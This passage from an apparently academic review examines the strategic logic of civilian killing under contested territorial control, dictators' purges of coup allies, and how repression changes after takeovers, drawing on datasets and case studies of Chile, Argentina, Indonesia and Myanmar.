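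Suppose s is 0.2, c is 0.3 and r is 4. The group then kills civilians when its control is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the enemy has the same costs and holds the remaining control, it kills them when the group's control is between 0.2 and 0.4. Neither side kills civilians when control is evenly split. The cutoffs at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 separate the five zones.

This result depends on the size of the reward. A reward of 4 means that civilians would accept an 80 percent risk of death to help the enemy, whereas Kalyvas assumes that most people value survival more than any such reward. If the reward is below 1, each side kills only where the other is stronger, which looks more like the Israeli pattern. A smaller reward can still lead a side to kill where it is stronger if control doesn't help it much in identifying defectors. For example, if a group with 80 percent control caught defectors only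 a third of the time, a reward of 0.5 would keep people defecting up to that level of control.

In the full version of the model, the group first bargains with its enemy over how much of the territory each will control. If they are fairly evenly matched, the group either shares control and kills suspected defectors or fights for the whole territory, depending on which it expects to work better. Partial control is therefore partly a choice, and groups choose it where killing civilians is effective. Kikuta and colleagues conclude that simple statistical tests, including those in the original study, exaggerate how much killing partial control causes. Bargaining of this kind seems common enough to matter, since 34 percent of territorial transfers in a dataset on African conflicts involved no violence.

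The peaceful deals in Powell's work may still leave civilians in danger. A government and a militia that agree to share power may avoid a war, but if both stay active in the same villages, each has a reason to kill civilians who help the other. Kikuta and colleagues cite Colombia, where a ceasefire reduced battles but may have left armed groups freer to kill civilians. They also warn that punishing groups for killing civilians could lead to more battles.

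### From places to periods

The zones in Kalyvas's theory are places in an ongoing war, and he describes the theory as "agnostic" about timing. Matching the zones to the phases of a takeover therefore depends on several further assumptions. If consolidation corresponds to dominant but incomplete control, and secure control to full control, the worst months for civilians would come fairly late in consolidation, when the new rulers are clearly winning but their rivals can still reach some people. The months when control is most evenly balanced would be quieter.

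The theory applies only if the rulers' rivals need help from civilians. This is plausible when the new rulers have won a civil war and the losers are still hiding in the hills. It is much less plausible after a coup, when the main threat may be a general who needs the support of a tank regiment. In that case, the theory gives the rulers no reason to kill civilians.

The model also assumes that people judge their safety by who controls their area today. Kalyvas argues that real villagers often did, because they had little news from outside and expected wars to be short. After a takeover, people may know that the government could fall, and someone who expects a counter-coup may keep quiet even with government soldiers on every corner. Denunciations would then start only once people believed that the rulers would last, which could be months after the soldiers arrived.

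Another difficulty is that killings may depend on a village's past as well as on how fully it is controlled now. A village has few defectors after years of full control, but just after control becomes complete it still has many people who recently helped the other side, and their neighbours can now name them without much fear. In the Argolid, people mostly took revenge when the risk of retaliation was low. Killings might therefore continue or even peak just after control becomes complete, when they should be falling if the claim about consolidation is right. Laia Balcells found that the past also mattered in the Spanish Civil War, although that war had front lines. The first wave of killings behind the lines was worst where the pre-war vote had been close, and later waves were worst in the places hit hardest by the first.

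Even if every district follows the predicted path, the country as a whole may not. In a hypothetical country of sixty districts, each district spends six months under dominant but incomplete control, and ten civilians are killed there in each of those months. If all sixty districts go through this phase at once, 600 people die each month for half a year. If one district enters the phase each month, the national figure is about 60 a month for roughly five years. The total is 3,600 deaths either way, but the national figures have a clear peak only in the first case.

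The prediction that there will be few killings under full control is about killing to deter defection, but rulers can have other reasons to kill. In Barrancabermeja, the paramilitaries also killed people in neighbourhoods they already controlled, to protect a trade in stolen petrol, run a protection racket and enforce their own rules of conduct. These motives remain after the last rival is gone. Kalyvas distinguishes violence in civil war from state terror, in which a government uses violence even though it faces no armed challenger.

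Finally, the theory treats a given level of control as having the same effect whether a group is gaining or losing ground. Jennifer Ziemke found that armed groups in Angola abused civilians more when they were losing ground, possibly to scare people out of changing sides. A ruler who is losing control may therefore kill more civilians than one who has the same amount of control but is gaining it.

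In the oldest statistical study of political killing, from 1935, Donald Greer counted executions by region under France's new revolutionary regime during the Terror of 1793–94. Most took place in and around Paris, near the frontiers and in regions that had rebelled, which suggests that the revolutionaries killed where they felt most threatened. But Greer didn't adjust for population, and comparing places can't show whether killing fell as the regime became safer. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same villages as control changed, as Grieco did in Sierra Leone. Attacks there were both more likely and more intense when territory was changing hands.

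## Why new rulers purge their own allies

After a coup, the people best placed to remove the new ruler are often the officers who helped carry it out. They command troops and have just shown they are willing to overthrow a government. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) gives an example from Chile. The commanders who deposed Salvador Allende in 1973 agreed to have one vote each in the ruling junta, decide everything unanimously, and rotate the chair. Augusto Pinochet, the army chief, held the chair first. He pressed the others into giving up the rotation and accepting majority rule, and later expelled the air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, who had objected and whose officers were rumoured to be planning a coup.

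The original agreement failed because nobody outside the junta could enforce it. This is the kind of commitment problem Powell describes, but it arises among the winners.

### Sharing power under the threat of a coup

Svolik models the relationship between a dictator and the ruling coalition, the allies whose support keeps the dictator in office. The dictator has to share power with them but can use the office to take more of it, and the allies can deter this only by threatening a coup. The dictator can also cheat without dismissing anyone. Rulers know more than their allies about how much money the government has, so they can understate the amount to be shared (Boix and Svolik 2009).

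The allies can't make binding promises either. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) notes that if they are strong enough, they do better by overthrowing the ruler than by accepting a payment. Raising a general's salary therefore doesn't make the general safe to keep. Magaloni's solution is for the ruler to give a political party control of appointments, so that loyal allies can expect good posts even if the ruler would prefer otherwise. New rulers often have no such party, or have one they can ignore.

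In Svolik's account, the allies see only unreliable signs of what the ruler is doing. A coup is dangerous and may fail, so they don't launch one every time they are suspicious, and the ruler can gain power through small, hidden steps. Svolik calls the regime a contested autocracy as long as the allies can credibly threaten a coup, and an established autocracy once the ruler is too powerful for them to do so. These two types of regime correspond roughly to consolidation and secure control, except that an established autocrat may still face a rebel army or a hostile neighbour.

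This account implies that a ruler's average risk of removal falls with years in office. Suppose 100 new rulers each face a 10 percent chance of removal every year while their regimes are contested, and a fifth of the survivors become completely safe at the end of each year. In the first year, 10 of the 100 fall. By the tenth year about 66 are still in office, but only about five of them are still at risk, so the average risk is below 1 percent. The average declines gradually even though each ruler's risk stays at 10 percent until it drops to zero. A graph of average risk therefore can't show when any particular ruler became secure.

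### Fear or opportunity

Many political scientists have argued that rulers purge when they feel threatened. This explains why a ruler would want to remove a powerful general, but not why the general would allow it. In Uganda, President Obote tried to weaken the army commander, Idi Amin, who responded by taking power in 1971. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. The army refused to obey his replacement and controlled the main government buildings within 17 hours.

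In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (2016) argues instead that rulers purge when their rivals are briefly too weak to respond. Sudduth also doubts that secrecy explains most successful purges, since other insiders usually see them happen. Kim Jong-un, for example, dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting.

Sudduth's argument rests on a game with two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how severely to purge the allies, who can then stage a coup or wait. A purge takes effect only in the second period, because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while. Let p₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now, and p₂ the chance that it would succeed later if there were no purge. A purge of severity c reduces the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The allies wait if this is at least as high as their chance today, which means that

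c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1.

For example, suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance of success now and a 50 percent chance later. The ruler can then carry out a purge of severity 1.5, which cuts the later chance to 20 percent, without provoking a coup. The allies never recover their strength, but they accept the purge because fighting now would give them no better odds.

A purge benefits the ruler because weaker allies can demand less. If winning a coup is worth 0.8 of the spoils of office, the allies would have needed 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to stay loyal in the second period. After the purge they need only 0.16. The ruler keeps the difference of 0.24, and therefore purges if the losses from doing so are smaller than that.

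If a coup is more likely to succeed now than later, the allies attempt it immediately whether or not the ruler purges anyone, much as Powell's militia attacks before its position weakens. So this theory predicts purges when the allies are weak but expect to recover.

### The first years after a coup

Sudduth argues that a new ruler's allies are poorly placed to resist a purge just after a successful coup. An officer will join a plot only if enough others seem likely to join. The coup has just shown that many armed people support the new ruler, so officers who might otherwise plot expect to fail. As loyalties change, the coup becomes a less reliable guide to the ruler's support. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and soon dismissed three officers from the group that had organised the coup. One of them, Major el Atta, later attempted his own coup, but too few officers joined and the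 government executed the plot's leaders.

To test the theory, Sudduth used news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. A purge meant dismissing, demoting or replacing potentially disloyal officers, or civilians in charge of the security forces. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in the data. Sudduth left out punishments of officers who had openly fought the coup that brought the leader to power, because counting them would have inflated the purge rate just after coups.

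Autocrats who had come to power in a coup were less likely than other autocrats to lose power in a coup during about their first three years, and more likely to purge during about their first six. Other autocrats faced a high risk of a coup at the start, which was when they purged least. This is the opposite of what one would expect if fear alone drove purges.

However, the purges themselves could partly explain the low risk after a coup. Sudduth measures risk by successful coups, and a ruler who quickly removes the most dangerous officers should suffer fewer of them. In a second test, leaders purged more, and removed higher-ranking officers, when their estimated risk was low for their country. But that estimate depends partly on whether the leader took power in a coup and how long ago, so the second test isn't independent of the first.

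The finding also seems to conflict with older work by John Londregan and Keith Poole, who found that a successful coup raises the risk of another for up to six years. Both could be right, since countries with recent coups may be dangerous for any ruler but less dangerous, at first, for a ruler the army has just installed. Any such advantage is temporary. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis with data from 1945 to 2024, finds that leaders installed by coups have shorter tenures than leaders who illegally extend their own rule.

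### Which allies go

Goldring and Matthews studied whom dictators remove after a regime-change coup, one that replaces the whole ruling group and not just the leader. Between 1946 and 2020, 147 autocratic regimes began this way. The study covers 289 members of 32 of these regimes' ruling bodies, such as juntas and party presidiums, between 1948 and 2000. It counts a member as purged if the dictator expelled that person from the ruling body and every other post with political power, which happened to 31 members.

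The study predicts that dictators will weigh the danger of keeping the original coup's organisers against the harm of losing officers of any kind. A regime born in a coup relies on its officers for defence against protesters and foreign enemies, at least until AI can do their jobs.

| Members of the ruling body | Purged, among main organisers of the coup | Purged, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
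| Military and security figures | 14 of 82 (17.1%) | 4 of 114 (3.5%) |
| Civilians | 1 of 9 (11.1%) | 12 of 84 (14.3%) |

Military and security figures were about five times as likely to be purged if they had been main organisers of the coup. The gap remained when Goldring and Matthews adjusted for factors such as time in office, earlier purges and failed coups, but the statistical evidence for it in those models was fairly weak. They had expected civilian organisers to be the most likely victims, but the data included only nine, too few to conclude much about them. President Taraki of Afghanistan left one of the nine, Hafizullah Amin, in place, and Amin later had him killed.

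The 32 ruling bodies aren't a random sample either, because Goldring and Matthews chose them for variety and for the quality of the records. Several lasted only days or months, which left little time for a purge, so the percentages probably understate the danger of serving under a dictator who stays in power.

Iraq shows how such purges work and how they can miss the most dangerous person. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, Salih Ammash and Hardan al-Tikriti led the coup of July 1968. Al-Bakr became president, Ammash interior minister and al-Tikriti defence minister. Saddam Hussein, another member of the ruling council, then persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning a coup. Al-Bakr removed al-Tikriti from office and later exiled him. A year after that, an assassin killed al-Tikriti in Kuwait. Ammash lost his post after another year and went abroad as an ambassador. From then on, al-Bakr mainly purged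 civilians.

Saddam had played only a small part in the coup and commanded no significant forces, so Goldring and Matthews don't count him as a main organiser. Nine years after al-Tikriti's removal, Saddam forced al-Bakr to resign and took over. When al-Bakr removed the two men with the most obvious means of staging a coup, he also removed Saddam's strongest competitors.

### Concentrating power after a failed coup

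Rulers also get an opportunity to purge when a coup against them fails. Sudduth argued this in a 2013 thesis, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, later tested the broader idea that failed coups lead to personal rule, in which the leader controls appointments, the security forces and the ruling party without needing allies' consent.

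A failed coup frightens the ruler but also reveals who is disloyal. The plotters end up dead, in prison or in hiding. Insiders who stayed out of the plot have learned that a rival faction might have replaced them, so they may accept a stronger ruler in exchange for keeping their positions.

Timoneda and colleagues use a 0-to-1 index of personal rule covering dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. In their model, the score drifts down slightly before a failed coup, then rises from 0.366 to 0.497 within two years. In Iraq, the score rose from 0.521 to 0.782 after a failed coup by security officers in 1973. Failed assassinations and new civil wars weren't followed by similar jumps, so danger in general doesn't seem to be the cause.

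One of the index's eight components records whether the leader arrests or kills officers without trial, so a purge automatically raises the score. Timoneda and colleagues therefore dropped that component and repeated the test for control of the security forces, and still found a clear increase. The evidence for personal rule as a whole is much weaker over the long run than over the first three years.

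The study estimated the causal effect of surviving a coup by comparing 23 leaders who survived one with a weighted group of leaders who later lost power in one. A year after the failed coups, the survivors' scores on the index were about 0.06 higher than the comparison group's. This comparison assumes that luck largely decides whether a coup succeeds. If the survivors were already stronger in ways the index misses, some of the difference would have appeared even without a failed coup.

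In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène carried out purges both before and after a failed coup. He had taken power in 1965 with the support of Colonel Tahar Zbiri, who then gained control of the army and growing influence in the 26-member ruling council. On 10 December 1967, Boumédiène reassigned or dismissed five council members, including several of Zbiri's allies. Four days later Zbiri sent tanks towards Algiers, but units loyal to Boumédiène stopped them. Boumédiène then abolished the general staff, took personal command of the armed forces and purged more former guerrilla leaders. By 1970 the council had only 14 members. The first purge looks like a response to a growing threat, while the later ones took advantage of Zbiri's defeat.

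### Whether purges prevent coups

Bove and Rivera argue in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* (2015) that purges usually backfire, because insiders who think they may be next have a reason to attempt a coup first. Their data cover 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004 and include 134 successful coups. Countries with more purges had a higher risk of a coup, even after adjusting for wealth, growth, protests, military spending and past coups.

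Bove and Rivera's count of purges comes from *New York Times* reports and includes jailings and executions of opponents both inside and outside the regime, so part of the result may reflect repression of the opposition. Rulers may also purge because they correctly sense that a coup is coming, in which case the danger of a coup would be causing the purge. As a partial check, they looked at purges from earlier years. Purges from two or three years before were clearly linked to coups, but the link was weaker for purges from the previous year.

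That delay is roughly compatible with Sudduth's theory. A ruler might purge allies while they are too weak to respond, then face a coup once they recover. The two studies also measure different things, since most of Sudduth's purges are dismissals and demotions, while Bove and Rivera count jailings and executions. Officers may accept a purge if they expect to be made ambassadors but resist it if they expect to be executed.

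Other evidence is mixed. Goldring and Matthews cite early findings that purges help dictators stay in power longer. Baturo and Olar find that moving officials between posts helps autocrats survive but that dismissing them doesn't. Since rulers choose when to purge, none of these comparisons shows what would have happened to the same ruler without the purge.

### What a purge reveals about the ruler

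A purge is therefore an ambiguous sign. It can mean that the ruler fears a coup, that the allies are too weak to stage one, or both, as often happens after a failed coup. Even the dismissal of an army chief proves little, because the ruler may have already won over the chief's officers or, like Sharif, may only think so. It is more useful to know who commanded the troops around the capital before the dismissal, and whether they obeyed the new chief.

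Sudduth's results support the claim that purges are common during consolidation, at least after coups, but they don't show that deaths are. Sudduth argues that killing many members of the ruling group at once is very rare and requires full control of the secret police or similar forces, which a ruler normally gains only after years of smaller purges. If so, dismissals would peak early and mass executions of insiders would come later, when the ruler is much safer. Sudduth assumes this rather than testing it, and some smaller killings don't fit the pattern. Sierra Leone's government executed Brigadier John Bangura within about three months of his failed coup in 1971, while President Siaka Stevens was relying on Guinean troops for protection.

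In Iraq, the large-scale killing of insiders did come late. Saddam executed most of his inner circle in 1979, eleven years after the coup that brought the regime to power. The executions fall under secure control if the phases start with the coup. But Saddam had only just become president, so they could fall under consolidation if the phases start with his presidency.

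## How repression changes in the years after a takeover

Most of the people whom new governments harm are outsiders, such as union organisers, students, villagers and members of banned parties, rather than generals or ministers. To see whether these outsiders are in most danger while the rulers are still insecure, we have to compare deaths during the seizure of power with deaths in the following months and years.

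### Deaths during the coup itself

In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) studied 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that people died in just under half of them.

Coup attempts against military governments killed fewer people than attempts against civilian dictatorships. De Bruin argues that officers in government are better at judging whether a coup will succeed and worry more about the damage from suppressing it by force. They also tend to fare better after losing power than other dictators, so they have less reason to hold on to it by any means. Coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers or enlisted men.

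However, a takeover with little violence is weak evidence that little violence will follow. The coups in Argentina in March 1976 and Myanmar in February 2021 were both nearly bloodless, but the resulting governments went on to kill thousands of people.

Monthly rates can also mislead when a seizure is very short. Thirty deaths in a one-day coup amount to a rate of 900 a month, so for coups it makes sense to report the number of deaths alongside the rate.

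Failed coups can be much deadlier if they split the armed forces. In *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, De Bruin (2016) reports that about a quarter of civil wars begin this way, and argues that the danger is greatest in countries with several independent security forces. Many rulers create such forces to protect themselves from the army. Coups against these rulers may be more likely to turn into wars, though they are no bloodier than other coups.

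### Comparing countries after coups

Most statistical studies of repression after a takeover use yearly scores for physical integrity rights, the rights not to be killed, tortured, made to disappear or jailed for one's politics. Curtice and Arnon examined coups from 1980 to 2015 and found that governments respected these rights less after both successful and failed coups. They argue that a government that has just survived or carried out a coup uses repression to deter those it has excluded from power and to take revenge. This retaliation lasted longer after failed coups.

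A failed coup leaves the old ruler in office, so if repression rises afterward, the arrival of new rulers can't be the whole explanation. Threats to whoever is in power may matter more. But the evidence on failed coups is mixed. In dictatorships between 1950 and 2010, repression was about the same in the year after a failed coup as in the year before.

Repression after a coup also depends on the kind of government the coup brings in. *Differences matter* (Pfaff and Bjørnskov, 2021), a study of coups from 1960 to 2010, found that respect for physical integrity rights fell when autocrats overthrew a democracy, although the effect faded over time. Civilian-led regimes, unlike military ones, were more repressive in the year after they took power. One possible reason is that a military government already commands the soldiers, while a civilian one has to worry about them as well as the public.

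Coups against dictators sometimes lead to democracy, and repression has tended to fall when they do, at least since the end of the Cold War. But about half install another dictatorship, and repression is then higher in the year after the coup than in the year before. The political scientist Jean Lachapelle also argues that coups tend to increase repression even when they remove an autocrat.

The deposed leader's supporters may be another part of the explanation. *Repression after Coups*, by Aaskoven and Bjørnskov, finds that coups in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 tended to increase repression, especially when they overthrew left-wing governments. Such governments often have the backing of organisations that can bring large crowds onto the streets. Chile in 1973 fits this pattern better than Argentina in 1976, where Isabel Perón's government was hardly left-wing by the time it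 fell, yet far more people died afterwards than in Chile.

New leaders may also use repression to build a reputation for using force. Licht and Allen (2018), in *Repressing for reputation*, argue that a change of leader leaves citizens unsure whether the state will still use force against protesters. Leaders who break with the old regime therefore have a reason to repress early, so that fewer people test them later. Leaders with close ties to the old regime can rely on its reputation. In data from 1990 to 2005, repression rose briefly under leaders who broke with the old regime, but not under those with close ties to it.

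This result supports only half of the claim about consolidation. Leaders who broke with the old regime became less likely to change the level of repression, in either direction, the longer they stayed in office. A ruler who became harsh in the first year and stayed equally harsh for the next ten would fit that pattern. The other half of the claim is that repression falls again once rulers are secure.

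| Study | Cases | When repression is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Curtice and Arnon | Successful and failed coups, 1980–2015 | After both, and for longer after failed coups |
| Pfaff and Bjørnskov | Coups, 1960–2010 | After autocrats overthrow a democracy, with an effect that fades |
| Licht and Allen | Changes of leader, 1990–2005 | For a short time, under leaders who break with the old regime |
| Aaskoven and Bjørnskov | Coups in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 | After coups in general, and especially those against left-wing governments |

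In 1981, Youssef Cohen, Brian Brown and A. F. K. Organski argued that much of the violence in newly independent countries came from governments extending their control, and wasn't a sign that those countries were falling apart. They linked violence to rapid expansion of state power, particularly where the state was weak to begin with. This resembles Powell's point that the speed of a shift in power matters more than who is ahead. But they studied collective violence of all kinds, including killings by rebels and crowds as well as by governments.

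### What yearly scores miss

Yearly scores are badly suited to a phase that may last only weeks. A common method compares the calendar year before a coup with the calendar year after it, leaving out the year of the coup because it belongs partly to each government. If the worst killing comes in the first few months, this method can miss it. In Chile, it would compare 1972 with 1974 and skip the last four months of 1973, when more than half of the recorded victims died or disappeared.

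The scores also can't be converted into death counts, because a country's score may fall by the same amount whether its government shot a thousand people or began to torture prisoners routinely.

Counts of individual killings avoid both problems and show a rather different pattern. Researchers have compared how many civilians governments and their supporters killed in the twelve months before and after each of 49 coup attempts against dictators between 1990 and 2014. For most types of coup, the median change was zero. Deaths fell after only one attempt and rose sharply after several. All seven coups that led to democracy had no recorded killings in either year.

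The typical coup in this period produced no visible peak in killing, and a few very violent coups account for the rise in the average. The counts probably miss some smaller incidents, particularly in countries with few reporters. They also cover only seven coups that installed a new dictatorship, the type most relevant here.

The worst violence can come months after a takeover. In Guinea, Captain Dadis Camara took power in December 2008, a day after the country's longtime dictator died, and some people welcomed the coup at first. Nine months later, security forces killed more than 150 people at a protest against the new government. Camara's hold on power was still weak, and one of his own aides shot and wounded him in December 2009, so the massacre counts as part of the consolidation period. Anyone who looked only at the first six months would have thought the takeover fairly mild.

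### Chile, 1973–1990

Chile's dictatorship is one of the best documented, because the elected government that followed set up a truth commission. *Deaths and Disappearances in the Pinochet Regime* (Freire, Meadowcroft and colleagues, 2019) turns the commission's report into a dataset of 2,398 victims, with dates and places where these are known. Dividing its counts by the number of days gives the following rates.

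| Period | Victims | Victims per day |
|---|---|---|
| 11–30 September 1973 | 633 | 32 |
| October 1973 | 504 | 16 |
| November and December 1973 | 137 | 2.2 |
| January 1974 to March 1990 | 1,124 | 0.2 |

Almost half the victims of a seventeen-year dictatorship died or disappeared in its first 51 days. The monthly totals for September and October look similar, but the coup took place on 11 September, so the daily rate had already halved by October. The last row overstates how many people the government killed, because the dataset also includes people killed by the government's armed opponents.

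The dataset is incomplete because the commission had only nine months to finish its work and couldn't force anyone to testify. According to Universidad Diego Portales' *Evolución número oficial de Detenidos Desaparecidos y Ejecutados Políticos* (2011), the official number of dead and disappeared rose from 2,298 in 1991 to 3,216 in 2011, although two of them later turned up alive in Argentina. The dataset therefore lacks about 800 cases. Even if all of these cases dated from after 1973, the daily rate for that period would rise only to about 0.3, roughly a hundredth of the rate in September 1973.

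It is harder to say whether consolidation was worse than the seizure. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Status of Human Rights in Chile* (1974) put the most moderate estimates of deaths in the first days' fighting at about 1,500, including 80 members of the armed forces. If that were right, more people would have died in those few days than in the rest of 1973. But decades of later investigation produced only about 3,200 names for the whole dictatorship, and the dataset has only 633 for all of September, so the early estimate was probably much too high.

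The boundary between the phases is also hard to set. If the seizure ended once the military controlled the cities, it took less than a day. *Chile: the balanced view*, a collection sympathetic to the coup, reports that the navy had taken Valparaíso by early morning and that Santiago needed only a few hours longer. Under the seven-day rule that Powell and Thyne use to identify successful coups, the first week of killing would count as part of the seizure. The dataset gives dates for individual victims, so researchers could check how much the choice of boundary matters.

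Freire and colleagues link the early peak to the Caravan of Death, a squad that tortured and killed dissidents. But they date its creation to October, so it can't explain the even higher rate in September. Armed resistance doesn't explain the killing well either. In the far north, the army had full control of public order from the first day, supporters of the old government didn't fight back, and the armed forces reported a single casualty. Yet soldiers and police killed prisoners there until early 1974.

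After 1973, the government relied more on making people disappear. Green Left's *Detained-disappeared in Chile* (1998), a list in an activist newspaper, gives these figures by year:

| Year | People who disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1973 (from September) | 632 |
| 1974 | 279 |
| 1975 | 85 |
| 1976 | 136 |
| 1977 | 35 |
| 1978 | 11 |
| 1979–1989 | 20 |

The newspaper doesn't explain how it compiled the list, so small differences between years may not mean much. The rise in 1976 is probably real, because the secret police were then hunting the leaders of the banned Communist Party. This rise came three years after the coup, long after the government had gained control of all the country's territory.

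Pinochet wasn't safe from every rival until about 1978. Gustavo Leigh, the air force chief who had objected to Pinochet's growing power, kept his command until Pinochet expelled him from the junta that July. The government had treated the emergency as over slightly earlier. *Agosto 1977 – Marzo 1990*, a chapter of the 1991 report by Chile's National Commission on Truth and Reconciliation, cites an August 1977 decree that dissolved the DINA, the main secret police force, on the grounds that the internal conflict was "already overcome". The state of siege ended soon afterwards.

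If Pinochet became secure in 1978, his security can't explain most of the fall in killing, which came earlier. The daily rate dropped by more than 90 percent between September and the end of 1973, when Leigh still commanded the air force. Perhaps the army had already killed, jailed or driven out most of the people it was looking for. Up to 200,000 Chileans went into exile, according to Freire and colleagues.

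Deaths fell sharply again around 1978, which fits the claim better. But the commission offers other explanations for the fall that began in 1977, including criticism of the DINA from within the government and pressure from abroad, particularly from the Carter administration. The DINA's successor, the CNI, also focused at first on gathering intelligence.

The CNI became more violent once the government faced armed opponents again. From 1979, exiled members of the Revolutionary Left Movement (MIR), a guerrilla group, secretly returned to Chile. In July 1980, they killed the army's intelligence chief, Lieutenant Colonel Roger Vergara. The CNI soon got a new director, and its abuses grew until they peaked in 1986 and 1987. In 1986, another guerrilla group tried to assassinate Pinochet and killed five of his guards. The following year, the CNI killed twelve of the group's members in a single operation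 and forcibly disappeared five others.

Governments tend to answer a challenge with force, a pattern political scientists call the "law of coercive responsiveness" (Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood, 2021, *Tenure through Tyranny?*). This would explain why killing can rise again under a ruler who had seemed secure. The commission describes the insurgency as real but doesn't judge whether it could have succeeded, so researchers could count the 1980s either as secure control or as a return to consolidation.

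In Chile, the choice makes little difference to the comparison of rates. Excluding deaths at the mass protests of 1983–85, the commission attributes about 160 deaths between 1978 and 1990 to state agents. That is about one a month, compared with several hundred in each of the first two months after the coup.

Deaths are also only a small part of the harm. The university lists 28,459 people whom a later commission recognised as survivors of political imprisonment and torture, almost nine for every person on the official list of the dead and disappeared.

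### Argentina, 1976–1983

Argentina's armed forces overthrew Isabel Perón on 24 March 1976. The country's truth commission later documented nearly 9,000 disappearances, most of them in 1976 and 1977. By 1980 disappearances had become rare.

The total is much more disputed than Chile's. Freire and colleagues report that human rights organisations often give a figure of 30,000, while the journalist Ceferino Reato counted 7,158 victims, including 743 summary executions. Jorge Videla, the first president after the coup, spoke of killing "about 7 or 8 thousand people". A higher total would change the timing only if the missing cases came disproportionately from the later years, and there seems to be no reason to expect that.

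The junta justified the killings by pointing to guerrillas who were already in decline when it took power. One of the two main groups, the People's Revolutionary Army, had lost a major battle at an army depot in December 1975, and soldiers killed its leader in July 1976. Most of the disappearances therefore came when the guerrillas had little chance of overthrowing the government. The army had already begun kidnapping and killing suspects in Tucumán province in 1975, so the coup expanded an existing campaign.

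Argentina's military presidents never became safe from their fellow officers. A general in Córdoba led a short rebellion in 1979, and in December 1981 the junta removed Videla's successor, Roberto Viola, after less than nine months in office. Under the strict definition, these presidents were still consolidating power when the disappearances nearly stopped. If the armed forces as a whole are instead treated as the ruler, with Viola's removal only a change of leader, then secure control began quite early, possibly in 1976 or 1977, and a good deal of the killing came after it.

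On either reading, the killing probably slowed because the armed forces had eliminated most of their targets. Neither reading fits the idea that rulers stop killing because they have become secure.

### Indonesia, 1965–1966

On 1 October 1965, a group of Indonesian officers abducted and killed six army generals. General Suharto defeated them within about a day, took control of the army and blamed the Indonesian Communist Party. Over the next six months, soldiers and civilian militias killed suspected communists across the country. A common estimate is half a million deaths, though some estimates are much lower and others reach a million or more.

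Nobody has a reliable monthly count of the deaths, but historians know roughly when the killing began in different regions. It became intense in Central Java after army commandos arrived in October, while the massacres in Bali came mainly in December. The deaths were spread over several months partly because the army didn't act everywhere at once. Most of the killing was over by March 1966.

The political dates are clearer than the death counts. President Sukarno was still in office during the massacres and had supporters in the armed forces. On 11 March 1966, he signed an order giving Suharto wide powers, and a year later the national assembly made Suharto acting president. If consolidation ended on either of these dates, the great majority of the victims died while it was still under way.

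Of the three completed takeovers, Indonesia's fits the claim best. The army had a political reason to act quickly, because the Communist Party had millions of members and could have mobilised them for Sukarno. But the party had no army of its own, and most of the victims were unarmed. By March 1966 the party had practically ceased to exist. The killing may have ended because Suharto had won, or because few organised communists were left outside prison. Both happened at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

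Repression continued in other forms. The new government held many thousands of people without trial, some of them until the late 1970s.

### Myanmar since 2021

Myanmar's army arrested the country's elected leaders on 1 February 2021, almost without bloodshed. Soldiers killed relatively few people in the first month, but in March, after mass protests and strikes had spread across the country, they killed several hundred.

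The Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a Burmese human rights group, documented about 1,500 people killed by the army and its supporters in the first year after the coup. By the fourth anniversary, the total had passed 6,000, so the yearly average over the next three years was at least as high as in the first. These are minimum figures, because the group lists only deaths it can verify, and many others have died in the fighting.

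The army was not secure during those years. From October 2023, an alliance of ethnic armed groups captured many towns and military posts in the north. In August 2024, one of these groups took the headquarters of an army regional command in Lashio. The army recovered the town after China pressured the group.

Myanmar is the only one of the four countries where the rulers remained insecure for years after the takeover. Deaths in Chile fell by more than 90 percent within a few months, but in Myanmar they didn't fall at all over four years. This fits the view that governments kill for as long as they face serious resistance, and counts against the idea that killing declines simply because rulers have been in office longer. But the killing also added to the resistance by driving many protesters to take up arms.

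### The crisis before the coup

Countries that have coups already differ from other countries before the coup. In the months before the September 1973 coup, Chile had a severe economic crisis, political murders, armed groups on both the left and the right, and a failed attack on the presidential palace by an army tank unit. Some of the later violence might have happened even if the government had survived, though probably not on the same scale or with the same victims.

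Wars cause a similar problem. *Grist to the mill of subversion*, an article on coups during counterinsurgencies, states that coups have historically been most common during insurgencies. It argues that strikes trigger coup attempts in these wars because soldiers see the strikes as a sign that the rebels are getting stronger. Fear of the rebels could later lead the same soldiers to arrest and kill strikers. The coup and the repression would then have a common cause, and a study comparing countries with and without coups would overestimate how much of the violence the coup caused.

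Comparing each country with its own past removes lasting differences between countries, but it can exaggerate the effect in another way. Davenport and colleagues followed leaders month by month in 69 African and Latin American countries from 1990 to 2006 and found that a coup is more likely when a government represses protest less than expected. Repression just before a coup may therefore be unusually mild for the amount of unrest.

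Suppose a government's repression in response to a given level of protest normally scores 50 on a 100-point scale. The score falls to 40, the army takes over, and the score returns to 50. A before-and-after comparison would show an increase of 10 points, although the new rulers are no harsher than the old ones usually were. A return to the usual level can't by itself explain an increase as large as Chile's, but it might explain some of the modest average effects in the statistical studies.

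The same research suggests that new rulers have a reason to be harsh, because a government that looks weak may invite a coup. But Davenport and colleagues find that the risk of a popular revolution rises when repression far exceeds what would be expected for the level of protest. Rulers who repress too little or too much are more likely to lose power, so those who remain in the data a few years later aren't typical of those who started.

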